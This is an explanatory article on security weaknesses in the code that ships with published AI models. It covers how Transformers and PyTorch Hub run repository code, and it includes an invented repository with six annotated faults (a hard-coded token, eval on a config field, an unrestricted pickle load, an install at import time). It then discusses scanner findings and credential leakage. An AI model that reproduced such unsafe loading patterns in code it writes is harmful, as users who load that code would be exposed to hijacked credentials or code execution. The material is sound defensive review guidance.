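# Unsafe initialisation code in published AI models: hard-coded credentials, loose dependencies and weak sandboxing

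## What runs when a published model is loaded

Unsafe initialisation code is Python code that ships with a published AI model, runs on the user's machine while the model loads, and has weaknesses that someone other than its author can exploit. Authors publish most openly available models on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where each model is a repository: a folder of files with a recorded history of changes, which anyone can download. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) surveyed five such hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* and put the number of models on Hugging Face in January 2026 at about 2.1 million. Users normally load a model with a single line of Python. For some models, that line also downloads program files from the repository and immediately runs them with the user's level of access to the machine.

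Loading a published model can be unsafe even if its author meant no harm. A researcher may leave a password in a file, or have the code fetch the newest version of a package, and the model will work normally until somebody finds the password or takes over the package. To judge whether a repository is safe, users therefore need to know which of its files run, when, and with what permissions.

### What a repository holds

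Most of a repository's size comes from its weights, the numbers that training produced. A small text file, `config.json`, holds settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Language models also need tokeniser files, which define how to split text into the units the model works on. A README usually explains how to load the model. Some repositories also contain Python files.

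Running a model's weights requires a program that defines the layers and the arithmetic inside them. For an established design, that program is already on the user's machine in a library, most often Hugging Face's Transformers. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the library has a configuration file for each design, which lists its settings, and a modelling file, which builds the layers from them. The repository then only has to supply data.

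This arrangement fails when the library does not yet include the model's design. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, so a configuration file could describe them completely. A newer model may have its own attention mechanism (the part that weighs each piece of the input against the others) or its own way of encoding word order, and a list of settings cannot express an operation that the library lacks. Shipping Python files with the model is much easier than leaving every user to rebuild the design by hand, and 1.74% of Hugging Face's repositories contain such custom code. They include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which has its own Python configuration file.

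### One loading call, in order

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* is a tutorial for authors who want to publish a model with custom code. Its example is ResNet, an image-recognition network, and the finished repository loads like this:

```python
model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d", trust_remote_code=True
)
```

The Transformers library starts by downloading `config.json`. According to a comment in Hugging Face's source code, it does this first partly because the download reveals the commit hash, which identifies the exact version. If the user has installed PEFT, a library for small add-ons called adapters, Transformers also looks for an adapter. If it finds one in a hub repository, it loads the base model named in the adapter's settings, so the model can come from a repository the user didn't specify.

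In the configuration the library then looks for an entry called `auto_map`. For the ResNet example the entry would look roughly like this:

```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration_resnet.ResnetConfig",
  "AutoModelForImageClassification":
      "modeling_resnet.ResnetModelForImageClassification"
}
```

Each line pairs one of the library's loading classes with a Python file and a class in that file. Authors can edit the entry by hand, but they usually call a registration function before saving the model, and the library then writes the entry. So far everything is text, and no code from the repository has run.

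The Python file can be in a different repository. If an `auto_map` entry begins with another repository's name and two hyphens, the library fetches the code from there. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to avoid `trust_remote_code=True` for my models*, a user had fine-tuned Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. The result would not load without permission to run custom code, although its repository held two weight files and no Python. The reply was that Phi-3's code was on the hub and not in Transformers, which added the model only in version 4.40. The fine-tuned copy had most likely inherited an `auto_map` that pointed to the original repository. A reviewer therefore has to read the configuration even when the repository contains no Python files.

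Before it fetches any code, the library checks the trust flag, the setting that allows custom code to run. In Transformers this is `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* advises users to turn it on only for repositories that they trust and whose code they have read, "as it will execute code present on the Hub on your local machine". If the user has set the flag neither on nor off, Transformers uses its own class for the design if it has one, according to the source file that imports repository code (Hugging Face, 2021). If it has none, it prompts the user, waits 15 seconds for a yes, and otherwise stops with an error. With the flag on, Transformers normally uses the repository's class even when it has its own. A user who turns the flag on out of habit may therefore be running a stranger's version of a design that needed no custom code.

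The `trust_remote_code` flag either allows a model's code to run or blocks it. It does not limit which files the code may open or which machines it may contact. The flag has also had gaps, and Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* closed one of them in June 2026.

Once it has permission, the library downloads the Python file and tries to import each package that the file uses. If any package is missing, it stops and prints the installation command. It does not install packages itself, so if a model installs software during loading, the model author's code is doing it. The library also downloads any neighbouring files that the first file imports, and the files that those import in turn. It copies them all into a cache folder under the commit hash; in version 4.35 of Transformers, the parent folder was called `transformers_modules`. If the user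 has not fixed the version, the library also logs a warning to check any newly downloaded file for added malicious code. This warning appears after the download, and the import follows immediately.

Python now executes the file from top to bottom before the library looks up the class named in `auto_map`. In the ResNet example this happens twice. The configuration class has its own line in the map, and the library needs the configuration before it can choose a model class, so `configuration_resnet.py` runs before `modeling_resnet.py`. The configuration file is easy to skip in a review because its name suggests a list of settings.

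Once the library has the class, it builds the model by running the class's `__init__` method. In the tutorial, this method calls `timm`, a separate library of image models, so third-party code runs too. The last stage is loading the weights, which Transformers starts by calling `from_pretrained` on the repository's own class. The class normally inherits this method from the library, but an author can replace it, and then custom code also controls how the weights are read.

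The same steps can run again for the tokeniser, which has its own loading call and can have its own custom class. Hugging Face's image-generation library Diffusers has the same flag, and vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, wraps the same import function from Transformers.

### Importing a file runs it

Programmers who come from other languages may expect an import to make definitions available and do nothing else. In Python an import is an execution. A short, harmless file shows which lines run when:

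```python
import torch                        # at import
from transformers import PreTrainedModel

print("loading the model file")     # at import

class TinyModel(PreTrainedModel):
    scale = 0.5                     # at import

    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__(config)    # when the library builds the model
        self.layer = torch.nn.Linear(config.width, config.width)

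    def forward(self, x):
        return self.scale * self.layer(x)   # when the model gets an input
```

Importing the file runs every statement outside a function, including those in the class body. A function's body runs only when something calls the function. The `print` line could have been a download, an installation or an operating system command, and it would have run before anyone created a `TinyModel`. Everything in the file except the body of `forward` is load-time code, meaning code that runs between the loading call and the moment the model is ready. The body of `forward` runs later, with the same permissions.

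A model's Python file can run even if the class named in the configuration does not exist. *Free Hugs*, by the security company Checkmarx, describes a test in which a tokeniser's configuration named a class that was missing from the file. Python executed the file before the library looked for the class and failed to find it. When loading ends in an error, the code may therefore already have run. Importing a Python file to see what is in it also executes it, so the safe way to inspect the file is to open it as text.

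These files run with the privileges of any local Python process, as Siddiq and colleagues write, though elsewhere they use the less exact phrase "full system privileges". The code can do whatever the user's account can do. On a personal laptop or a training server, that usually includes reading documents and environment variables, opening network connections and starting other programs. The code can also read credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let their holder act as their owner. A Hugging Face access token is likely to be available, because logging in saves it in a cache folder by default, according to Hugging Face's *Sharing*, and a program running under the user's account can ordinarily read that folder.

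### The same thing in PyTorch Hub

PyTorch, the library on which most of these models run, has a simpler hub. The author puts a file called `hubconf.py` in a GitHub repository and writes a function in it for each model. When a user calls `torch.hub.load`, PyTorch downloads the repository, imports `hubconf.py` and calls the function for the requested model. PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025) describes this as importing the package as if the user had installed it. Here too, the file's top-level statements run first. `hubconf.py` and its functions are entry points, where the loading library first runs the author's code and from which it reaches the rest. In Transformers, the entry points are the files named in `auto_map`.

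PyTorch Hub's trust flag, `trust_repo`, was added in version 1.12. Before that, `torch.hub.load` assumed that the user trusted the repository, as the developers acknowledged in PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement*, the change that introduced the flag. At first the flag's default setting only raised a warning, and PyTorch's documentation for version 2.2 still gave that default. The current default is `"check"`, which makes PyTorch look for the repository in a list on the user's disk and ask for confirmation if it is not there. Confirming adds the repository to the list permanently, so the confirmation also covers anything the owner publishes there later. PyTorch's source code contains a short list of owners who are trusted from the start, including PyTorch itself and Facebook's research group. The flag also applies to listing a repository's models and printing a model's help text, because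 those commands run code from the repository too.

### Weight files: pickle and safetensors

Weight files can also carry code. PyTorch traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding each object. Through a method called `__reduce__`, an object can specify a function for Python to call during rebuilding, so opening the file runs the function. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work on pickled models that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The safetensors format removes this problem by storing only weights and text metadata, and Hugging Face has Transformers load safetensors files whenever the repository has them. Pickle is still in use, and the helper function that PyTorch Hub authors use to download weights has a `weights_only` setting that blocks complex pickled objects.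 PyTorch recommends this setting for untrusted sources, but it is off by default.

A repository with safetensors weights can still be unsafe, because the format protects only the step that reads the weights, and the repository's Python files run before that step. Custom code can also open its own pickle file even when the official weights are in safetensors. A model page that advertises safetensors is accurate about the weights, but readers can easily take it as a claim about the whole repository.

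### Who is supposed to check

Every model download involves the model's author, the hub and the user. Siddiq and colleagues describe how each has some reason to think that another has checked the model. Users rely on the hub's interface and reputation, and treat a high download count as a kind of endorsement. The hub relies on authors to publish responsibly, while authors rely on the hub to verify what they upload and isolate it when it runs.

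The hub's own documentation does not support these assumptions. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still warns users to be careful, and it suggests loading custom code from one fixed commit so that later changes are not loaded. The instruction to read the code first leaves the main check to the user, who is often the person least able to do it. The `trust_remote_code` flag is off by default, although Siddiq and colleagues count `trust_remote_code=True` among the defaults that users trust. Many users copy the loading line from the model's README, and Checkmarx found READMEs from Apple and Microsoft with the flag already set to true. It is quite possible that nobody in this chain has read the code, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

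A reader of the code should look for different things depending on who wrote it. Siddiq and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker, a developer who uploads harmful code on purpose and an intruder who has taken over a respected maintainer's account. Both put harmful code in the file, where a careful reader or a scanner that knows the pattern could find it. They distinguish these attackers from the honest author with little security training, whose model may contain "unsafe initialization code, hard-coded credentials, or insecure dependency calls" that others can exploit after publication. Unsafe initialisation code, as defined at the outset, is written by this third kind of author.

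An honest author's code can work as intended on the day it is published and still cause harm later, because it relies on something other people can use or change, such as a token that any reader can copy, a package that a stranger can update, or a setting that somebody else can edit. Reviewers therefore learn more by asking who besides the author could change what each line does during loading than by asking whether the code is malicious. For example, if an author leaves a hub token with upload permission in a published script, anyone who finds it can replace the model's code under the author's name, and the next user will load the model from a hijacked account.

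## Listing the code that will run, and how common it is

A review of a model repository starts with a list of the files that will run during loading. Most repositories are small enough to list these by hand. The reviewer finds the entry points, follows their imports and calls, and sets aside the files that are never reached. The list is valid for only one version, so it helps to record the commit hash first. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models*, an older edition of the tutorial on custom code, mentions a button in the hub's commit history that copies the hash.

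### Finding the entry points

To list the code that a Transformers model will run, a reviewer can check the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` and in the tokeniser's settings file, `tokenizer_config.json`. Searching by file name is not enough. In MosaicML's MPT-1B, discussed in the forum thread *Why is the "Use in Transformers" button displaying wrong thing?*, the configuration class is in `configuration_mosaic_gpt.py`, which follows the naming convention, but the model class is in `mosaic_gpt.py`. A search only for names beginning with `modeling_` would miss this main file.

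File names are still a useful second check. Siddiq and colleagues looked for `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` and `hubconf.py`, and for Python files whose names begin with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. Transformers will not normally run a file with one of these names unless an `auto_map` entry points to it or another listed file imports it.

Whether a model author's `__init__.py` runs depends on the kind of hub. Python runs this file when a program imports anything from its folder. Hugging Face's source code shows that Transformers copies only the files it needs into its cache and adds its own empty `__init__.py`, so the author's version usually does not run. PyTorch Hub downloads the whole repository, and the author's version does run.

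In `hubconf.py`, functions whose names start with an underscore are helpers. PyTorch omits them when it lists a repository's models, but an entry point can still call them. The file also has a `dependencies` list of the outside packages the model needs.

### Following the imports

The reviewer notes two kinds of import in each entry file. A relative import, which has a dot before the name, refers to another file in the same repository. Any other import refers to a package installed on the machine.

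Transformers finds relative imports by searching the text for lines of the form `from .name import`. It will therefore download a file even if the only line importing it is in a comment block or an unused function, and that file may never run. The search also cannot follow a path through nested folders. In the 2026 forum thread *Interest in preprocessing utilities for multifile model uploads*, a developer with a large project complained about this and had written a tool to merge everything into one file. The limitation makes review easier, because Hugging Face's tutorial tells authors to keep the files in one folder, which leaves few places to look.

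The library is more thorough with outside packages. Before running a custom file, it parses the code and imports every package the file mentions, even if the import statement is inside a function that nothing calls. It skips imports inside `try` blocks and imports that depend on certain checks for optional libraries. Importing a package runs its top-level code, so the list should include every outside package mentioned anywhere in a downloaded file.

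### An invented repository with six faults

The repository below and all the names in it are invented, and the code is too abridged to work as a model. Its `config.json` lists `HeronConfig` and `HeronModel` under `auto_map`, and `tokenizer_config.json` lists `HeronTokenizer`. The configuration also has a text field, `attention_scale`, set to `"64 ** -0.5"`. The letters A to F mark faults that an honest author might have added for convenience.

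```python
# ---- configuration_heron.py ----
from transformers import PreTrainedConfig

class HeronConfig(PreTrainedConfig):
    model_type = "heron"

# ---- modeling_heron.py ----
from transformers import AutoModel, PreTrainedModel
from .configuration_heron import HeronConfig
from .kernels_heron import attention

class HeronModel(PreTrainedModel):
    config_class = HeronConfig

    def __init__(self, config):
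        super().__init__(config)
        self.scale = eval(config.attention_scale)      # D

    @classmethod
    def from_pretrained(cls, *args, **kwargs):
        model = super().from_pretrained(*args, **kwargs)
        model.encoder = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
            "example-lab/heron-encoder",               # C: no version given
            trust_remote_code=True,                    # E
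        )
        return model

# ---- kernels_heron.py ----
import subprocess, sys
try:
    from heron_kernels import attention
except ImportError:
    subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-m", "pip",
                    "install", "heron-kernels"])       # B
    from heron_kernels import attention

# ---- tokenization_heron.py ----
import pickle
from transformers import PreTrainedTokenizer

STORAGE_TOKEN = "not-a-real-token"                     # A

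class HeronTokenizer(PreTrainedTokenizer):
    vocab_files_names = {"vocab_file": "vocab.pkl"}

    def __init__(self, vocab_file, **kwargs):
        with open(vocab_file, "rb") as f:
            self.vocab = pickle.load(f)                # F
        super().__init__(**kwargs)

# ---- export_old.py ----
import os, sys
os.system("tar -cf backup.tar " + sys.argv[1])         # unsafe, never reached
```

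| Fault | What the author did | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left a token for a storage service in the tokeniser file | As soon as the file is public |
| B | Had the code install a package during import | When Python imports `kernels_heron.py` and the package is missing |
| C | Loaded a second repository without a pinned version, that is, without fixing it to one commit | After the main weights load |
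| D | Applied `eval`, which runs text as Python code, to a configuration field | When the library builds the model |
| E | Fixed the trust flag to `True` for a sub-model | In the same call as C |
| F | Opened a pickle file without restrictions | When the library builds the tokeniser |

The two `auto_map` entries lead to the configuration, modelling and tokeniser files. The modelling file imports `kernels_heron.py`, which therefore belongs on the list although its name fits none of the usual patterns. Its installation command runs only because of the `try` block. Without the block, the library's package check would find `heron_kernels` missing and stop before the file could run.

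Loading the model never runs `export_old.py`, because no code that runs during loading calls it. The script builds an operating system command from whatever the user types after its name, a well-known mistake that a scanner may well report as the most serious problem in the repository. A reviewer concerned with loading can still put it aside. Fault A is an exception, because a published token is exposed whether or not the code containing it runs. Anyone could copy the token even if it were in `export_old.py`, so a search for credentials has to cover every file.

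Because of faults C and E, the review also has to cover the `heron-encoder` repository. A user who loads this model also runs any custom code in that repository, so it needs its own list. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a call without a version uses the `main` branch, which normally means the newest upload. The encoder's owner can therefore change its files after the reviewer has listed them, without touching the repository under review.

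### Following the calls

In a long file, it also helps to know which functions will run during loading. A call graph records which functions call which others. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the best-known tools for building call graphs from Python source. To find the reachable code, a tool starts with the entry points and adds every function they call, then every function those call, until a round adds nothing new.

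A reviewer should choose the starting set carefully, because much of a model's code has no caller in the repository. In the listing, no line creates a `HeronModel` or a `HeronTokenizer`, because Transformers creates them and also calls `from_pretrained`. A tool that started only from the top-level statements of the listed files would find B but miss C, D, E and F. The reviewer should therefore count as entry points the `__init__` method of each class in `auto_map` and every method that replaces one of the library's own.

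Even with the right starting set, a call graph of Python code is incomplete. A Python program can work out which file to import while it is running, for instance from a configuration field, so the file cannot be determined from the source alone. It can also generate code as text and execute it. Fault D is a small example of running code held as text, because `eval` runs code stored in `config.json`, which a call graph of the Python files does not cover.

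Ordinary model code can also lead to missed calls. Hugging Face's ResNet tutorial stores two classes in a dictionary, uses a configuration field to choose one, and passes it to another library. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) lists passing code around like this as a main source of missed calls. Others are `with` blocks, which call two methods without naming them, and properties, which look like stored values but run a function when a program reads them.

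Their experiment compared the "not reachable" verdicts of Joern, a code-analysis program, with what happened when they ran the code. They tested asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains. In asciinema, Joern's graph led to only 11 of 134 functions, but 113 of the other 123 ran. Restoring four of the missing links in the graph made 50 of those 113 functions reachable. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran. Five of the functions that ran despite being marked unreachable contained code flagged by security rules.

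These error rates are probably much worse than a reviewer should expect. They come from two small programs, neither of them a model repository, for which Joern's graph disagreed with a hand-drawn one. *DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) made a broader comparison, between PyCG's graphs and recorded runs of 39 Python projects. PyCG missed 51% of the recorded calls. Most of those were calls to Python's built-in types, as Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski explain, and a reviewer loses little when a tool misses a call that appends to a list. The causes of the errors are more likely to apply to model code than the percentages are.

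"Not reachable" is best read as "no path found". The reviewer reads the reachable files first and searches them for `importlib`, `__import__`, `exec` and `eval`, and for any command that starts another script. If one of these turns up, the reviewer puts every file it could load back on the list. The reviewer can also run the loading call in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do, while a coverage tool records which lines execute. This can prove that a function runs, but a function that did not run this time may still run on another machine or with different settings.

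### How many repositories contain custom code

Siddiq and colleagues applied this procedure to whole hubs. From a published list of 15, they chose the five that were open to the public, gave access to data on all their models, worked with the standard loading calls, and allowed custom code. The five were Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, ModelScope (a Chinese hub from Alibaba), OpenCSG (which also hosts copies of models from elsewhere), and OpenMMLab (a collection of computer-vision projects). They counted a repository as having custom code if the hub had tagged it `custom_code` or if it contained a file with one of the names listed earlier. They included all of OpenMMLab's repositories because it has its own loading library.

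The last three columns of the table show the percentage of repositories with custom code in which each scanner found at least one problem. All three scanners perform static checks, which inspect code without running it. Bandit looks for risky patterns in Python's syntax, Semgrep matches code against a large set of rules, and CodeQL turns a program into a database and can trace how data moves through it.

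| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | none |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | none |

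The five hubs have 46,097 repositories with custom code, which the study rounds to about 45,000. The number of different programs must be lower. OpenCSG gained 1,013 such repositories in June 2024 and 3,863 in August, more than three-quarters of its total, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute the surge to a new feature that copied repositories in bulk from other sites. Some of these copies may well be on Hugging Face too. The count also includes any repository with an `__init__.py`, although Transformers would normally ignore that file.

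On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers link the peaks to the releases of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in April. After each release, thousands of users published adapted versions. If the original model's code has a fault, these copies can inherit it, even when their owners wrote no Python themselves. Text-generation models make up 64.4% of the custom models on Hugging Face.

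The collected repositories contained 128,487 Python files, an average of fewer than three each. To find the ones that matter during loading, the researchers used JARVIS, a call-graph tool that builds on PyCG and that Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023) presented in *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python*. JARVIS takes account of the order of statements and where each call comes from. It left 67,009 files, or 52%. Like `export_old.py`, the rest have no path leading to them from an entry point. A typical review therefore involves one or two files, so the advice to read the code before loading a model is more realistic than it sounds.

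### What the scanners found

The scanners report individual findings, and one repository can have hundreds, so a few large repositories can dominate a hub's list of common weaknesses. Bandit produced about 95,000 findings from 2,824 repositories on Hugging Face. On ModelScope, it produced about 20,700 from 215 repositories, an average of nearly 100 each.

The study sorts its findings by Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software weakness. On Hugging Face, 80.5% of Bandit's findings are CWE-703, poor handling of exceptional conditions. Almost all of these are `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false and are harmless in most model code. Excluding them leaves about 20,750 findings. Nearly half of the remaining findings are possible hard-coded passwords (CWE-259), the category of fault A. About a fifth are downloads without an integrity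 check (CWE-494), most of them from Hugging Face with no fixed version, as in fault C.

Semgrep's results are closer to the faults that matter during loading. On Hugging Face, 65% of the findings with a CWE number concern unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), which includes opening pickle files as in fault F, and 19% concern `eval` (CWE-95), as in fault D. These percentages appear to leave out 1,946 matches of a rule about using the NumPy library inside PyTorch code. Unsafe deserialisation makes up 38% of all of Semgrep's roughly 4,600 matches. It is still the most common type on all five hubs.

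CodeQL adds little. On each of the three hubs where it found anything, over 95% of its alerts concern comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing, which an attacker seems unlikely to measure while a model loads. Among its findings with a CWE number, cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and poor input validation (CWE-20) are the most common on Hugging Face. On PyTorch Hub, by contrast, Bandit's most common finding is operating system command injection (CWE-78), with 42 cases, but with only 26 repositories, one careless project can skew the results.

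According to the study's discussion, low-severity patterns such as `assert` "appear in 60–80% of affected repositories", but in the results that range is the share of findings that are `assert` statements. The tables do not show how many repositories contain one. The study also concludes that most repositories have weak defensive coding, but Bandit, the scanner that flagged the most repositories, flagged 5,031 of the 46,097, or 11%.

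Most of these findings are security smells, patterns that often accompany a vulnerability but do not prove one. The `eval` in fault D is a smell in any repository. It becomes exploitable if someone other than the author can change `attention_scale`, and a scanner that matches the word `eval` does not check that. Siddiq and colleagues used only static tools, so their figures show how often risky patterns occur in files that loading can reach, but not how many of those patterns an attacker could exploit.

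The paper calls its results a lower bound because JARVIS may miss files that Python imports dynamically. That is true of the number of files, but the scanners examined each file JARVIS identified in full, including functions that never run during loading, such as `forward`. This inflates the number of findings, and nobody has measured which of the two errors is larger.

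## Finding and removing credentials in model code

Fault A in the invented repository is one line in `tokenization_heron.py` that assigns an access token for a storage service to the variable `STORAGE_TOKEN`. No other line in the listing uses the token, but anyone has been able to copy it since the file became public. Such a line is usually quick to find, but removing it properly takes longer because copies of the file may already exist by the time someone notices the token.

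### How credentials get into model code

Authors often write loading code while part of the model is still private. The weights may be in a private repository or a storage bucket (a folder on a cloud provider's servers), and the code needs a token to fetch them. Training code may send progress reports to a logging service, which uses a key to identify the team. If the model builds on a gated one, which only users approved on the hub can download, the code needs an approved user's token. Typing the token into the file makes the code work on every colleague's machine. The code still works after publication, so the author sees no error that would prompt them to remove the token.

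Credentials are also unsafe in private repositories. In 2016, attackers found login details that an engineer had left in a private GitHub repository and used them to steal the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers (Biringa and Kul, 2025, *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*).

Some authors publish a credential without typing it into code. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes dataset owners who exposed the tokens they used for uploading, typically in a notebook, cache file or backup uploaded by accident. In the invented repository, `export_old.py` creates `backup.tar`, and an author who uploads the whole folder would publish that archive too.

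### Why deleting the line is not enough

Hub repositories use Git, which keeps every version of a file. Deleting a token from a file leaves the old version in the history, where anyone can open it. People who loaded the model before the change also have the old file in their Transformers cache.

Forks and mirrors hold more copies that the author cannot edit. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, small packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an AI agent. They still found credentials in more than 50 independent forks after owners had removed them from the original repositories. Deleting a fork may not end the exposure. The security company Wiz searched the GitHub accounts of leading AI companies, including deleted forks, and SC Media reports that a Hugging Face token in one deleted fork exposed nearly 1,000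 private models.

Container images can also keep credentials that developers have deleted. An image is a packaged file system for running a program in isolation, and developers build it in layers. If one layer adds a file containing a token and a later layer deletes the file, it is hidden from the running program but remains in the earlier layer. Any image built on top of that one also contains the token.

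Most owners do not even delete the line that contains the credential. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*, tracked packages on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, and found that 85.91% of those with leaked secrets still contained them when a new version was released. The security company GitGuardian has repeatedly tested a set of leaked credentials that were valid in 2022, and *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026.

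### What a finder can do with a token

A read token lets its finder download whatever the owner's account can download, which may include private models, unpublished datasets and gated models. A write token also lets the finder upload and replace files, and so change the code that other people load. Some tokens give administrative control over an organisation's account.

A single request to the `whoami` function in Hugging Face's API returns a token's permissions and its owner's identity and organisations, according to NHIMG, a group that writes about machine credentials. Ayrey's team found 787 working Hugging Face tokens in public datasets, of which 237 could write and 70 had administrative rights over an organisation. Permissions on cloud keys also vary. Of 3,343 working Amazon keys, Ayrey counted only 907 that could list storage buckets.

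Loading a model should need only read access, so a write token in loading code always grants more access than the task needs. For fault A, the reviewer would check what else is in the bucket and whether the token can write to it. A read-only token for a bucket of files that are now public exposes very little. If the token can write, and older versions of the tokeniser still fetch their vocabulary from the bucket, someone who found the token could replace a file that users open as a pickle.

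### How secret scanners work

Secret scanners look first for known formats, which they store as search patterns. Google's keys typically start with `AIza` and Hugging Face's tokens with `hf_`, while a private key file has a standard header line. Zhou and colleagues counted 736 patterns in TruffleHog and 166 in Gitleaks, two widely used free scanners. Pattern matching works poorly for credentials with no fixed format. For example, the key for OpenCage, a service that looks up locations, is 30 letters and digits. To find such a key, a scanner can search for nearby words like `key` or `password`.

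Many scanners also measure how random a string is, because providers generate keys at random and people write words. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is a character's share of the string, and the sum runs over all the distinct characters. The invented token `not-a-real-token` has 16 characters and an entropy of 3.08 bits. The maximum for that length is 4 bits, reached when no character repeats. The file name `configuration_heron` scores 3.54. Biringa and Kul use 3.5 bits to separate short, password-like secrets from more random ones. A scanner that flagged everything above that value would report the file name and miss the invented token. A real access token would normally score higher, but a password that someone chose to remember might not. Commit hashes cause false alarms because they look as random as keys but are public.

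Some scanners then test whether the credential is live by using it in a harmless request to the provider. TruffleHog calls a credential verified if the provider accepts it. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* states that the hub runs TruffleHog on every push (each upload of changes) and emails the user only about verified secrets. It also warns that an unverified secret may still work, since the test can fail for reasons such as a network error. A scanner also needs a test for the specific service. If the token in fault A belonged to a laboratory's own storage server, TruffleHog probably could not verify it, so the author would receive no email.

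To compare scanners, Zhou and colleagues labelled secrets by hand in about 1.8 million files from GitHub, PyPI and small apps hosted on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. They measured precision, the share of a tool's findings that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that it finds. Gitleaks did best of the six existing tools. Its precision was 61.29% on GitHub but 26.60% overall. Its combined score for precision and recall on PyPI, whose Python packages most resemble model code, was less than half its score on GitHub. The researchers' own tool, KeySentinel, reached 91.18% precision and 81.71% recall, though they had also built the benchmark.

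A string can count as a real secret in such a test without giving access to anything. Zhou and colleagues scanned one company's internal code and asked its developers about 104 of the findings, of which 38 were valid. Some strings are hard even for people to classify. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) describes an example configuration for the program Apache Airflow with `airflow` as its password. The human annotators labelled this a secret "out of caution", while the language model treated it as a harmless placeholder.

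### The 10,097 "hard-coded passwords"

Siddiq and colleagues ran several scanners for risky code and malware on the repositories, but no dedicated secret scanner. Their figure for credentials on Hugging Face comes from Bandit, which reported 10,097 possible hard-coded passwords (CWE-259) there. Three of its rules produce such findings:

| Rule | What it reports |
|---|---|
| B105 | A string assigned to, or compared with, a variable that has a suspicious name |
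| B106 | A string passed to a function under a suspicious argument name |
| B107 | A string used as the default value of an argument with a suspicious name |

Bandit's source code treats a name as suspicious if it is a word such as `password`, `pwd`, `secret` or `token`, or contains one set off by an underscore. Bandit checks that the value is a string, but not whether the string looks like a credential.

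This causes trouble in language models, where a token is usually a piece of text and has nothing to do with access. Transformers tokenisers have seven standard special tokens, which mark things like the start of a text or the padding after a short one. Their names include `bos_token`, `eos_token` and `pad_token`, and all seven match Bandit's pattern. The number of findings depends on how the author lays out the code, as this example with three invented values shows:

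```python
# Three findings under B105, one for each line
bos_token = "start"
eos_token = "end"
pad_token = "filler"

# One finding under B107 for the whole function
def __init__(self, vocab_file, bos_token="start",
             eos_token="end", pad_token="filler"):
    ...
```

Bandit's B107 check stops at the first match in each function, as does the corresponding loop in Bandit's newer source code. A tokeniser that lists its seven special tokens as defaults in one function, which is a common layout, therefore produces one false positive, whereas one that sets them in seven separate statements produces seven.

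Many of the 10,097 findings are probably of this kind, though this is an inference because Siddiq and colleagues do not break the number down by variable name. It fits the sample, since they selected models partly by looking for tokeniser files, and nearly two-thirds of the Hugging Face models generate text. The other scanners' results also support it. Hard-coded credentials were not among Semgrep's three most common weaknesses on Hugging Face, and the third had only 96 findings, so Semgrep reported at most 96 hard-coded credentials there. The corresponding limit for CodeQL is 26. The comparison is rough, since Semgrep and CodeQL may have had few rules for credentials in Python.

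Siddiq and colleagues defend their method by citing earlier work that put Bandit's precision at 90.79%. That figure covers the whole tool, so it is little guide to the precision of a rule that matches the word `token` in files where the word nearly always refers to text. Bandit's documentation for *B107* warns that the check "can be noisy and may generate false positives". The 10,097 findings are best treated as places to look for credentials, and nobody yet knows how many contain one.

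Bandit reports fault A because `STORAGE_TOKEN` matches its pattern. The finding has the same low severity and medium confidence as one for `pad_token`, so a reviewer has to look at the values to tell the two findings apart. Bandit would miss the token if the variable were called `storage_key`, since `key` is not on its list. It would also miss Hugging Face's example of a leaked secret, which is in a variable called `api_key`.

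### What searches of Hugging Face have found

The largest study of credentials in code on AI hubs covers hosted apps, not model repositories. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public apps for *Your Space is My Zone* from Hugging Face, ModelScope and Replicate, a company that runs AI models as online services. These apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, run on the platform's servers and let visitors use a model through a web page. The researchers extracted the text files from the apps' source code and container images and searched them for credentials with KeySentinel.

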